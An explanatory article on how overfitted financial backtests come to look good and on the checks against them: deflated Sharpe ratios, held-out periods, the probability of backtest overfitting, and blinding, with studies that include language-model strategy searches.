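# Blind testing and pre-registration as checks on financial forecasting claims

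## How worthless forecasting models come to look good

Blind testing and pre-registration are used to check claims that a person, firm or computer model can predict financial markets. Investors and researchers use them alongside held-out data and independent replication. All four are needed largely because anyone who tries enough trading rules on past prices will find one that fits those prices well but predicts nothing.

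Take a fund that advertises a trading strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 over the past five years. A return is the percentage gain or loss on an investment over some period. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above what a risk-free asset such as a government note pays, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. With mean excess return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ per period, and $q$ periods in a year, the annual figure is

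$$SR=\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}.$$

A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 12% a year, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.2, which is high. *Week 10*, a set of course slides on backtesting, puts the long-run ratio for the US stock market at about 0.40.

The advertised return on a strategy comes from a backtest, a simulation of how the strategy would have performed on past data, so nobody actually earned it. Data the researcher used to build or choose the strategy are in-sample, and all other data are out-of-sample. An overfitted strategy fits the noise in the in-sample data, so it does well on those data and then fails out-of-sample. A backtest can also go wrong through look-ahead, the use of information that was not available at the time of the simulated trade.

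Whether the 1.2 is believable depends partly on sampling error. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) starts from the economist Andrew Lo's result that, over $y$ years, the estimated annual ratio follows roughly a normal distribution around the true one, with variance $(1+SR^2/2q)/y$. For a strategy whose true ratio is zero, the standard error is therefore $1/\sqrt{y}$, or about 0.45 over five years. This figure is a baseline because it assumes independent, normally distributed returns. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a different variance for markets where turbulent days come in clusters. With a standard error of 0.45, the advertised 1.2 is 2.7 standard errors above zero, and a single worthless strategy would do that well about once in 270 attempts.

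The backtest is respectable evidence if the fund wrote down one strategy and tested it once, but the advertisement would read the same if the fund had tested a thousand and picked the best. In that case 1.2 would be a poor result, because the best of a thousand independent worthless strategies would beat it 97 times in 100.

### Why finance invites overfitting

The signals are weak. The same slides give the long-run Sharpe ratio of value investing (buying stocks that look cheap) as about 0.30, well below the standard error of a five-year estimate. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.40 needs about 25 years of returns before its expected estimate is two standard errors above zero. A researcher who ranks strategies of that quality by five-year backtests is therefore ranking them mostly by luck.

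Backtests are also limited to a single history. Unlike a physics experiment, that history cannot be repeated under different conditions, and the textbook chapter *The Dangers of Backtesting* concludes that a backtest "is not an experiment". New data arrive only as time passes, so researchers all test their ideas on the same decades. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) cites a count of at least 316 factors, or characteristics supposed to explain why some stocks earn more than others, that researchers had already tested on stock returns.

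Trials cost almost nothing. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had a language model propose a strategy, backtest it and revise it, a hundred times per search. One search took between 28 and 80 minutes and cost about 1.80 dollars with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or 6.80 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In 16 control runs, the system was free to report its best find, and it reported one every time. The out-of-sample confidence interval included zero for all 16.

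Finally, a real pattern can disappear once other traders learn of it, because their buying and selling moves prices in the direction that removes it. When a strategy disappoints, its promoter can therefore claim that this is what happened, and a few years of poor returns will seldom show whether the pattern ever existed. Bailey and colleagues say bluntly that, for seasonal trading rules found through a search, the effect never existed.

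### The best of N worthless strategies

We can calculate how good the best result of a search will look through luck alone. Suppose a researcher backtests $N$ independent strategies on $y$ years of data, each with a true annualized Sharpe ratio of zero. Each estimated ratio is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{y}$. The highest estimate will therefore equal, on average, the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws divided by $\sqrt{y}$.

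Write $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ for its inverse. On average one draw in $N$ exceeds the level $\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$, which is 2.33 for $N=100$, and the largest draw tends to land near there. It overshoots by a wide margin more often than it undershoots by one, however, so its average is higher. Extreme-value theory supplies the correction. As $N$ grows, the largest of $N$ normal draws, suitably rescaled, comes to follow a Gumbel distribution, whose mean is the Euler–Mascheroni constant $\gamma\approx0.5772$. The unit of that rescaling is the gap between the first level and a second, slightly higher one, $\Phi^{-1}(1-1/(Ne))$, which is 2.68 for $N=100$. Adding $\gamma$ times the gap to the first level, and then converting back to annual Sharpe ratios, gives

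$$E[\max\nolimits_N]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right].$$

For 100 strategies, the bracket is 2.53. Dividing by $\sqrt5$ gives 1.13, the expected Sharpe ratio of the best of 100 worthless strategies over five years. For 1,000 strategies, the bracket is 3.26 and the expected best Sharpe ratio is 1.46.

The bracket never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which grows very slowly. In a five-year backtest, the first ten trials bring the expected best to 0.70, while going from 100 trials to 1,000 adds only 0.33. A modest search by one person with a spreadsheet therefore produces most of the inflation that a much larger search would, and is enough to make a backtest look impressive.

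The same formula, solved for $y$, gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. This is the number of years at which the expected best of $N$ worthless strategies falls to some chosen level $S$:

$$\text{MinBTL}\approx\left(\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\frac1N)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\frac{1}{Ne})}{S}\right)^2<\frac{2\ln N}{S^2}.$$

With $S=1$, the limit is 45 independent trials for five years of data and seven for two years. The paper presents the minimum length only as a necessary condition, so a longer backtest may still be overfit.

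Random data behave as the formula predicts. Harvey (2015) began a presentation with a chart of an attractive strategy that had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic (the distance from zero in standard errors) of 2.91. He then showed that it was one of 200 random series with a true mean of zero. Those two figures imply about eight and a half years of data, for which the formula gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 0.95 among 200 series.

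Bailey and colleagues ran a more realistic version. They generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, as a random walk, and then searched 8,800 monthly trading rules for the best one. Each rule specified the business day to enter, how many days to hold, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule was to buy on the eleventh business day of the month and hold for four days. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the chance that its true ratio was below zero was less than 1% according to a conventional test.

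The formula assumes that the rules are independent, but most of the 8,800 rules in that example were near-copies of one another. Buying on day eleven and holding for four days, for instance, is almost the same bet as holding for five. The expected best from 8,800 independent rules would have been about 1.9, whereas the figure of 1.27 is roughly what 100 independent rules would yield.

There is no reason to expect the winner of such a search to keep winning. In a similar demonstration in *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016), the best rule on random prices scored 1.59 in-sample and −0.18 out-of-sample. When the 2014 paper simulated strategies whose cumulative profits tend to drift back toward a fixed level, those with the best in-sample records went on to lose money, because the search had picked those whose profits were unusually high and about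 to fall back. The paper concludes that a good backtest may be a sign of losses to come. However, its evidence consists of simulation and an assertion, not backed by measurement, that most hedge-fund strategies behave this way, so zero profit before costs seems the safer expectation.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

If luck alone produces 1.13, then 1.13 and not zero is the figure a strategy picked from 100 has to beat. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this into a test. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds what the best of that many worthless trials would show on average. For $T$ returns with an estimated per-period ratio $\widehat{SR}$, skewness $\hat\gamma_3$ and kurtosis $\hat\gamma_4$, it is

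$$DSR=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\widehat{SR}-SR_0}{s}\right),\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{T-1}\left[1-\hat\gamma_3\,\widehat{SR}+\frac{(\hat\gamma_4-1)\,\widehat{SR}^2}{4}\right],$$

$$SR_0=\sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right].$$

The threshold $SR_0$ is the same expected maximum, with $1/y$ replaced by $V$, the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. By convention, $SR_0$ is zero for a single trial. The numerator measures how far the strategy's estimated Sharpe ratio is above the threshold. The denominator $s$ is the standard error of that estimate, adjusted for non-normal returns.

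That adjustment can matter a lot. Negative skewness means occasional large losses, and high kurtosis means that extreme returns are common. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. The probability that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero is 0.982 if the returns are normal, but 0.913 if they have a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. Strategies that make small, steady gains but occasionally crash look safest when measured over periods without a crash.

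For the fund in the advertisement, assuming normal returns and trials that differ only by luck, the figures are as follows.

| Independent trials | Expected best of that many worthless strategies, five years | Years of data at which the expected best is 1 | Deflated Sharpe ratio of the advertised 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 | 0.56 |
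| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 | 0.28 |

With a single trial, the deflated ratio would be 0.996. Five trials are enough to bring it below 0.95, the usual standard. These values are like confidence levels, so 0.95 does not mean that the strategy has a 95% chance of working. That chance also depends on what share of similar strategies work. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list this confusion among five common errors, along with ignoring multiple testing.

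Harvey and Liu reach a similar correction by a different method. They compute the chance that at least one of $N$ worthless strategies would do as well as the reported one, $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance for a single strategy. They then find the Sharpe ratio that would have that probability in a single test. In their example, an annual ratio of 0.75 over twenty years has a $p$ of 0.0008. After 200 tests, the probability rises to 0.15 and the ratio falls to 0.32, a cut of about 60%. Investors customarily halve reported Sharpe ratios to allow for trying many strategies, but Harvey and Liu call this a serious mistake because their method cuts very high ratios by much less than half and marginal ones by more.

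An earlier paper by Gençay, *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), applies the deflated ratio to a live search. A language model composed a hundred strategies on US stocks for 2017–2021, and software recorded every trial. The best of the 102 recorded trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, higher than that of holding the stocks. The threshold for that many trials was 1.21, and the strategy's deflated ratio was 0.86, below the required 0.95. Over 2022–2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it gained 4.7% while the stocks gained 40.8%.

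Short test periods raise the threshold steeply. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) recorded 545 trials and evaluated its strategies over 139 days. For one strategy, it gives a threshold daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, equivalent to an annual ratio of about 4.

All of this depends on $N$, the number of trials, which usually only the searcher knows. Bailey and colleagues say that researchers almost never report it, and that without it nobody can assess the risk of overfitting. A fund that ran 1,000 trials but reports only ten raises its deflated ratio from 0.28 to 0.87. Even a candid researcher will find it hard to decide what to count. Abandoned ideas count, and arguably so do other people's trials on the same data if their failures steered the researcher elsewhere. The researcher can only guess how many of those there were.

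Near-duplicate trials can make the threshold too high or too low. In the searches that Gençay ran, about a hundred nominal trials amounted to 6 to 8 independent ones by one measure and 14 to 32 by another. Using the full hundred as $N$ overstates how far luck could raise the best score, which errs on the side of caution. But the duplicates also have similar scores, which shrinks $V$ and lowers the threshold. Gençay proves that, for all but the smallest searches, one more trial with an average score lowers the threshold, because $V$ falls faster than the count term rises. A searcher could therefore help a favoured model pass by adding mediocre duplicates, even while reporting every trial truthfully. Gençay proposes fixing a minimum value for $V$ before the search begins.

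The record must also contain more than a tally. *VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that jointly search for trading signals, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for 20 portfolios selected from 852 and acknowledges that the selection inflates the figure. The full deflated Sharpe ratio could not be computed because the system had stored a summary ratio for each portfolio but not the returns needed to calculate skewness and kurtosis.

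### Errors that deflation misses, and four safeguards

Deflation corrects for picking the luckiest of many honestly computed backtests, but it does not correct for look-ahead. *What survives honest evaluation?* tested this by planting a strategy that used the next day's return. The strategy had an in-sample Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a deflated ratio of 1.00. Its out-of-sample Sharpe ratio was 51.5 because the later data contained the same leak, so setting data aside would not have exposed it either. A ratio of 35 is obviously implausible, but milder cases are more dangerous because they are harder to notice. For example, a simulation might pick stocks from today's list of large companies, which leaves out those that went bankrupt, or trade on the revised value of an economic statistic months before the revision. The paper discloses that Gençay's own stock list partly had the first of these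 faults, though the bias favoured the active strategies that the paper went on to reject.

A backtest can also look good because it leaves out trading costs. These include commissions, the spread between buying and selling prices, fees for borrowing stock to bet against it, and market impact, which is the price movement caused by a large order. Gençay charged 0.01% for commission and 0.02% for the spread. At those rates, a strategy that trades an amount equal to its whole portfolio every day would pay about 7.6% a year. With a standard deviation of 10%, that would lower a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 to about 0.44. A longer backtest or an accurate count of trials won't reveal the omission, and neither will a held-out period simulated without the same costs. The choice of software adds some uncertainty too. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that the same strategy can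 produce materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, even after it has passed every correction for multiple testing.

Fraud differs from the other three in intent, but it can look like any of them. A manager may invent returns, which no formula applied to those returns will detect by itself, or may report real returns and hide how they were selected. Bailey and colleagues describe a manager who sends half of a mailing list a forecast that the market will rise and the other half a forecast that it will fall, then drops those who received the wrong forecast and repeats this each month. After ten months, one recipient in 1,024 has seen ten correct forecasts in a row. Leaving out the number of trials behind a backtest costs investors the same whether or not the analyst means to deceive them. Bailey and colleagues call it "a similar kind of fraud", though they suppose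 that most analysts who do it sincerely believe their results.

The four safeguards address different problems on this list. To guard against overfitting, researchers set aside a stretch of data, called a held-out period or holdout, and use it only for the final test. Blinding hides outcomes, dates or identities from the person or model that makes or judges a forecast, which guards against look-ahead and judgements biased toward a known answer. Pre-registration creates a dated public record of the hypotheses and analysis before anyone has seen the results, which guards against hidden trials and rules changed after the fact. In independent replication, other people test the claim on the same data or new data, and they can catch coding mistakes, missing costs and fabrication that the first team overlooked or did not want to find.

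Full replication requires the strategy's rules, which many firms will not release. Without them, outsiders cannot rerun the backtest, count the trials or look for leaks in the data, so they can judge only what the firm forecast before the event.

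## Held-out periods and how they are used up

A holdout is a stretch of data that influences no choice about a strategy, including the choice of which strategy to report. The researcher builds and selects the strategy on the remaining data, fixes it, and runs it once on the holdout. Because the strategy does not depend on the held-out data, its Sharpe ratio there is an unbiased estimate of its true ratio under the conditions of that period. This holds however many other strategies the researcher tried and discarded beforehand.

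The estimate is imprecise, however. If the fund that advertised a ratio of 1.2 had held back two of its five years, the standard error would be $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. A strategy with a true ratio of 1.2 would then fall short of two standard errors about 60% of the time. Gençay calculates that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of held-out data to reach two standard errors. A profit on held-out data also proves little by itself. In one of Gençay's tests, a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over nine held-out years.

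### Ways to divide the history

The simplest design is a single split, which holds out the last part of the history. In walk-forward testing, the researcher trains a model on the first few years, tests it on the next block, adds that block to the training data, and repeats until the data run out. In cross-validation, the researcher cuts the history into blocks and tests on each one in turn, after training on all the others. Purged cross-validation does the same but deletes some training data on either side of the test block. On ten years of data, the four designs compare as follows.

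| Design | Least training data behind any test | Years tested | Training on data later than the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split, last two years held out | 8 years | 2 | None |
| Walk-forward, starting after year four, one-year tests | 4 years (average 6.5) | 6 | None |
| Five-block cross-validation | 8 years | 10 | Yes, starting the next day |
| The same, purged by a month on each side | about 7.8 years | 10 | Yes, at least a month away |

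No design can do well in all three columns, as Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proved. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest share of the history that any tested model trains on, and $\beta$ the share that the tests cover between them. Suppose the earliest tested day is day $p$ of $T$. All the tests fall on day $p$ or later, so $\beta\le(T-p+1)/T$. The model tested on day $p$ has only $p-1$ earlier days to learn from, so if it trains only on the past, $\alpha\le(p-1)/T$. Adding the two gives $\alpha+\beta\le1$. Anything above 1 has to come from training on the future:

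$$\alpha+\beta\le1+\Lambda,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the largest share of the history that any model trains on from after the start of its own test.

Training on future data does harm partly because forecast periods overlap. If a model predicts the return over the next 20 trading days, Tuesday's target and Wednesday's have 19 days in common, so training on Tuesday's and Thursday's outcomes in effect reveals Wednesday's. Li ran five-fold cross-validation on pure noise. The correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.32 with the days shuffled at random among the folds, but 0.004 with the folds kept as unbroken blocks, even though the models trained on just as much future data. The harm therefore depends on how close the future data are to the test period, and a gap longer than the forecast horizon removes most of it. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022), for example,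 deletes five days on each side of the test block.

Li's proof shows that no gap between the training and test data helps if markets change. A model trained on 2022–2026 and tested on 2018 has learned from the kind of market that came later, which no trader in 2018 could have done. The 2022 study uses a single chronological split for some of its analyses to check that its results did not depend on the order of the data.

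### How repeated looks use up a holdout

Any of these designs stops working once the researcher changes the rule in response to the held-out results. Suppose someone builds a rule on eight years of data and it scores 0.2 on the two years held back. The researcher looks at where the rule lost money, adds a filter, tests again and gets 0.6. Another filter gives 0.4, so the researcher drops it and tries a third. The held-out prices never enter the fitting program, but the researcher is using the held-out scores to choose between versions. That is also a way of fitting, so the final score is an in-sample figure. If all the versions are worthless and independent of one another, the formula for the best of $N$ gives an expected best score of 1.1 after testing ten versions on a two-year holdout.

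Even a few looks that seem proper can use up a holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip. Half the records were for training and half were the holdout. Their simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and exceeded one standard error in both, which sounds like a sensible precaution. The analyst then combined the 500 variables with the strongest training correlations into a simple vote. The vote scored over 63% on the holdout, although no method could be expected to beat 50% on new records.

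The 63% accuracy arises because about 500 of the 10,000 variables pass both checks by luck. Their average correlation with the holdout labels is about 0.015, which is too weak to be useful in a single variable. Over 500 variables, though, these slight advantages add up to 7.6, against a standard deviation of about 22 for the total. A normally distributed total with that mean and standard deviation is above zero 63% of the time. Checking each variable against the holdout leaked a little information about its labels, and this inflated the accuracy measured in the final test on the same holdout.

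A researcher can also use up a holdout without opening the data file. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, point out that any seasoned researcher knows how markets behaved over the test period and may design the strategy accordingly, "consciously or not". Someone who sets aside 2020–2022 already knows that shares crashed in March 2020 and recovered quickly, and that stocks and bonds fell together in 2022. A rule that buys after sharp falls and avoids long-term bonds when inflation rises will do well on that holdout, and the researcher can truthfully say that nobody had run it on those years before. Language models trained on text from the test period have the same problem.

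### A holdout that can answer many questions

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the analyst never sees the holdout and can query it only through a program called Thresholdout. In each query, the analyst requests the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct predictions. The program computes this average on both the training data and the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which has random noise added to it, the program returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program stops answering queries when the budget runs out.

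The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's record. Because of the noise, the answers barely depend on any single record, so an analyst who relies on them cannot tailor a model to the quirks of that sample. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of queries that expose overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported accuracy to within about four percentage points.

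The theorem assumes that the records are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the queries are bounded averages, and that the analyst has no other access to the holdout. Tests on market data violate all three assumptions to some degree, because turbulent days cluster and market conditions change, a Sharpe ratio is not a bounded average, and anyone can look up past prices.

The required sample size is a further obstacle. To answer 100 queries to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, on a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million records. According to the paper, the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and the experiment worked with a holdout of 10,000. Still, five years of daily returns provide only about 1,260 records. The practical lesson for finance is probably to set a budget in advance for how many answers may come from the holdout.

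### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey and colleagues think an ordinary holdout is the wrong tool for backtests, both because of the researcher's prior knowledge and because of the amount of data it uses. They cite advice against holdouts on samples of fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. Holding out the end of the history means developing the strategy without the most recent and relevant data, while holding out the beginning means testing it on the least relevant. Choosing a different period may also change whether the strategy passes.

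They also argue that a holdout does not account for how many strategies the researcher tried. This objection is sound for a holdout the researcher has consulted repeatedly, but I would not extend it to one used only once, because a worthless strategy then has the same small chance of passing no matter how many others the researcher tried first.

The number of strategies matters again when a firm tests many of them on held-out data, because about five in every 100 worthless ones will pass at the 5% level.

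Their alternative tests the procedure that chose the strategy:

1. Put the returns of all $N$ strategies tried into a table, with one column per strategy and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number $S$ of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Record the rank $r$ of that strategy among all $N$ on the other half, where $N$ is the best rank.
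5. Repeat for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner on one half falls below the median on the other:

$$PBO=\frac{\#\{c:\ r_c/(N+1)<\tfrac12\}}{\binom{S}{S/2}}.$$

If the strategies differ only by luck, the winner is about equally likely to land above or below the median, so a value near 0.5 means that the selection achieved nothing. The paper suggests rejecting anything above 0.05.

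They tried the method on their search of 8,800 monthly trading rules. On random prices, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and the probability of overfitting was 55%. They then planted a real effect by raising returns in the first five days of each month. The best rule's ratio rose only to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. The method therefore distinguished the two cases much better than the Sharpe ratio did, although a 5% cutoff would still have rejected the real effect.

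Ranks show only how strategies compare with one another. The strategy that fell from 1.69 to 0.18 in Gençay's search came with a probability of overfitting of just 0.01, because most of the other candidates were losing money on new data and it kept its high rank. Conversely, if all the candidates are good and perform about equally well, none will consistently beat the rest, and the probability will be misleadingly high.

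The method also needs the returns of every strategy tried. Leaving out failures biases the result, and so does adding strategies that are bound to fail. Bailey and colleagues warn against using the probability to guide a search, since the search would overfit to it. An investor who sees only a fund's returns cannot compute the probability, because the returns of the discarded strategies are missing.

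### What happened to strategies after launch

Nobody can have studied data that did not yet exist when the strategy was fixed. In *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues used such data, at least six months of it for each strategy, to examine 888 strategies from Quantopian, a now-closed website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. Part of this weak relationship was inevitable, because an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4, which would hide most real differences in skill. Their other main finding was that the more backtests a user had run, the further the later results fell short of the backtest, which is better evidence of overfitting.

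Professionals did not do much better. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) compared backtests with live results for strategies that 15 investment banks sold to clients. From about 3,000 strategies, they selected 215 that had enough data, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The average strategy had 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The median deterioration was 73%. Only 18 of the 215 strategies did better live than in the backtest, and 65 had a negative live Sharpe ratio.

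The financial crisis of 2008–2009 does not explain this, because the median fall was still 62% when Suhonen and colleagues compared only the three years on either side of launch. The Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. Overfitting would produce such a gap, since a complex rule has more settings to adjust to past noise.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026), a newer and larger study, points to a different cause. Liu examined 1,726 strategies that ten institutions marketed between 2009 and 2025, scaled each to a volatility of 10%, and compared the six or twelve months before launch with an equal period afterwards. Annual returns fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points, which at that volatility lowers the Sharpe ratio by 0.21 to 0.31. The bank study found a much larger drop, but it used whole backtests, so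 the two figures are not directly comparable.

Liu then measured each strategy against the average of others of the same type, such as momentum strategies, which buy recent winners. After this adjustment, the backtest had almost no power to predict live returns. Most of the apparent skill came from a good period for that whole type of strategy. Strategies launched after the strongest runs deteriorated by over four percentage points more than those launched after the weakest.

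Liu considers the measured decline a lower bound, because the data leave out trading costs and any strategy that an institution designed but never launched. Liu works for an asset manager, Resonanz Capital, which supplied the data. Whether the institution overfitted the rule or launched it at a flattering moment matters little to a buyer, but it matters for the design of holdouts, because many of these strategies would have passed a test on a period from the same good years.

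Some decline in performance on new data is normal even without a search or a lucky launch date. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) derives how much of its in-sample Sharpe ratio a single fitted model keeps on new data. The share is lowest when the true ratio is low, because more of the fit is then estimation error. Returns on published predictors also decline after publication, perhaps partly because people who have read the research trade on it.

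### A holdout that opens once

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that limits a holdout to one use. A language model proposes trading rules in a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code tests them, first on a discovery period. At most three rules go on to a validation period, where the code divides the 5% error rate by the number of rules. The software opens the final holdout only after writing a permanent receipt, and if it crashes after that, the holdout still counts as used.

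One rule passed every test. On Mondays and Tuesdays, if the premium was high enough, it sold options expiring that day that insured the buyer against a fall in QQQ, a fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies. The model generated the rule in its thirteenth run.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 2024 – August 2025 | August 2025 – February 2026 | February – August 2026 |
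| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Sharpe ratio after costs | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

In the holdout, the rule still made a small profit and passed eight of the nine tests. But profit per trade had fallen by about 90%, and it lost money in one half of the period, so Zhang rejected it. Half a year is too short to show that the rule is worthless, because the standard error of the annual ratio is again about 1.4. For the same reason, the validation ratio of 3.34, which rested on 43 trades, was much weaker evidence than it looked, and someone who had stopped there would have invested on the strength of it.

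The procedure nearly failed because the file with the rule's exact specification was missing when Zhang came to open the holdout. Before reading any held-out data, Zhang rebuilt the specification and confirmed that it reproduced the recorded discovery ratio to six decimal places. Guessing at the specification and adjusting it after seeing the holdout would have wasted the test. In another project, every rule had already lost money in validation, so Zhang left the holdout unread and available for later use. The lock controls only the program's copy of the data, so a researcher can still find out elsewhere what the market did.

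### Why counting trials cannot detect leaked data

A holdout does not protect against leaked data, even if it is used only once. Gençay showed this with a planted strategy that used the next day's return and had a Sharpe ratio of 35. Gençay reports that the strategy passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio test and the probability of backtest overfitting test, but the published results give a figure only for the first.

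The trial count affects only the threshold of the deflated Sharpe ratio, which over $y$ years is at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/y}$ for $N$ independent worthless strategies. For luck to produce a Sharpe ratio of 35 in five years, $N$ would have to be around $10^{1330}$. The test correctly rules out luck, but it cannot distinguish skill from leaked future data. The strategy that uses leaked data earns a high average return in the recorded data, so it will win on any half of the blocks and again on the other half, giving a probability of overfitting of about zero.

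An accurate trial count doesn't help against a leak, which can produce its result at the first attempt. If a milder leak lifted a worthless strategy to a ratio of 1.5, the verdict would depend on how many other strategies the researcher had tried, which has nothing to do with the leak. Zhang's records include a real example. Of 138 hypotheses about hourly bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Kalshi, the only one that passed used trading volume from the same window as the outcome it was meant to predict.

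Someone can find such errors by checking when each input became available, or prevent them by building the software so that strategies cannot use later data. Gençay restricted the language model's own search in this second way, limiting it to a list of inputs that excluded future information and to trades on the day after a signal. An outsider cannot do either, but can ask for forecasts of future events, which a strategy that depends on tomorrow's return cannot supply.

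## Blinding the analyst, the data and the model

Locking a holdout keeps a program from reading later prices, but it does not remove what the researcher already knows about the period or what a language model learned about it in training. Blinding withholds information that could bias the work. Hiding the outcomes stops analysts from adjusting a method until it gives the answer they expect. Hiding names and dates stops forecasters from drawing on what they remember about a particular company in a particular year. Hiding the source of a forecast stops a judge from rating it higher because its author is famous.

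### Blind analysis in physics

Physics provides a clear example of hiding outcomes from the analyst. In the early 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass with an apparatus whose result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to set the angle near 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact value. Dunnington could then look for errors without knowing which corrections would bring his result closer to the accepted value, and he measured the angle only when he had finished.

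Physicists now often do the same with software that adds a secret constant to the result. The team can still find mistakes, because a faulty correction makes parts of the data inconsistent with each other whatever the constant is. Once the team has settled every choice in the analysis, it subtracts the constant and publishes the result.

The physicists who run the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors tested whether their team would notice a real effect, which hiding the result does not show. In September 2010 a few of them secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues found it, analysed it for six months and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake.

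Dunnington's method worked because the exact angle existed nowhere outside his laboratory. Market prices are public, so adding a secret constant to twenty years of stock returns would not fool anyone who remembered the period or could look up the originals. A finance team can still hide the link between its forecasts and the returns by shuffling the returns among the dates. Programmers can then debug their code without learning whether the strategy works, and a large profit points to an error. Shuffling doesn't stop forecasters from remembering what happened, however, so researchers who test on past data have mostly tried to hide which company and which date the forecaster is looking at.

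### Blind tests with price charts

An early use of blinding in finance tested chartists, who look for shapes in past prices that they believe precede a rise or a fall. In 1959 the statistician Harry Roberts plotted a year of weekly price changes generated from random numbers. The result looked much like a chart of the Dow Jones index, including the patterns that chartists trade on. In *A Random Walk Down Wall Street* (1973), the economist Burton Malkiel described showing a chartist a chart that his students had drawn from coin flips. The chartist wanted to know the company's name so that he could buy the stock immediately.

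One chartist's result is only anecdotal evidence. In 2010 Jasmina Hasanhodzic, Andrew Lo and Emanuele Viola ran a larger test as an online game. Players saw a chart of real returns next to a chart of the same returns in shuffled order, and learned after each guess whether they had picked the real one. They did consistently better than chance. Turbulent days cluster in real markets and shuffling breaks up the clusters, so a player could identify the real chart without being able to predict prices.

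Judges can assess forecasts without knowing who made them. A judge deciding whether a prediction like "markets look vulnerable this autumn" came true may be generous if they know that a celebrated investor made it. Removing the name and mixing the prediction with others, some of them random, prevents this. If a forecast gives a number, a date and a scoring rule, a computer can score it without a judge.

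### How contestants undid Optiver's masking

Names and dates are hard to hide because the remaining data may reveal them. Optiver, an Amsterdam trading firm, sponsored a forecasting contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. It was one of several that trading firms ran there at about the same time, according to Void (2022). Entrants received ten minutes of orders and trades for a stock and had to predict its volatility over the next ten minutes. The contest covered around 100 stocks and required about 150,000 forecasts.

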